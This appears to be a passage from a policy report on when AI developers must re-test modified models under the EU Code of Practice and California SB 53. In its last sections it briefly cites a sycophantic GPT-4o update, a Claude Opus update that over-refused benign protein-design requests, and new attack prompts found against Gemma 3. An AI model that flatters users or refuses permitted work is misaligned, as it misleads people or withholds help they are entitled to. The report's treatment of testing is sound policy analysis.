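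*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that a developer training, for example, an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model together could demonstrate the safety of Opus and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. This approach is reasonable for risks that depend mainly on capability, because a model that can't design a weapon is less dangerous even if it refuses less often.

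The status is not evidence that the smaller model refuses the same requests, because the benchmarks measure capability and the third condition covers only known differences. As DeepSeek's distilled 32B model showed, two models built on the same base can differ greatly in how often they answer harmful requests, and a developer that had not tested for this difference would not know about it.

The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15. The duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected enforcement to be gradual and to have significant effects by mid-2026.

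### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A system card can serve as this report.

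Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a report. The law also leaves the method of assessing risk to the framework, and sets no fixed list of tests to repeat. Customers can at least compare the published criteria with what the developer does. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, and provides for civil penalties.

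The law defines a frontier model more precisely, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. If a developer used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 10²⁵ for later training, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law. A new router or classifier adds no training, and a developer could plausibly argue that it does not modify the model.

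*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that in November 2026 California was still deciding how to implement the law. By 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the term "substantially modified".

### How much to test again

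One argument for lighter re-testing is that it costs less. Collecting 6,658 examples for each of 32 slices would mean sending about 213,000 requests to each version. Lighter re-testing could also save time, since the EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations.

Delaying a model change for testing can cause harm. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout. If OpenAI had needed to complete 20 business days of testing before the withdrawal, the faulty version would have stayed in use for about a month. A rule that keeps the old version by default could also delay a fix when the old version is dangerous.

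The main argument against lighter testing is that developers can't reliably predict which changes matter. Even training on arithmetic made a small model refuse less often. One update to Claude Opus hardly changed its refusals, but the next more than doubled its refusals of benign protein-design requests.

A light test can also miss a new weakness. For example, replaying old attack prompts on Gemma 3 would have given its developer little reason to start a full evaluation, but a new search found many prompts that worked.

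Under both the EU Code and SB 53, the developer makes the initial judgement about whether a change is large enough to require more work. It also bears the cost of that work, which gives it an incentive to judge the change too small. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal requirements to disclose and re-evaluate changes, so such duties are compatible with technical progress.

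A provider has the strongest case for acting quickly when it can quickly undo the change, as with a new system prompt or a return to a version it has already assessed. It could make such changes at once, disclose them and test them afterwards. New post-training deserves more caution because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Before releasing a retrained model, a developer should at least compare it with the old version on the same harmful and harmless requests, replay the old attacks and search for new weaknesses.
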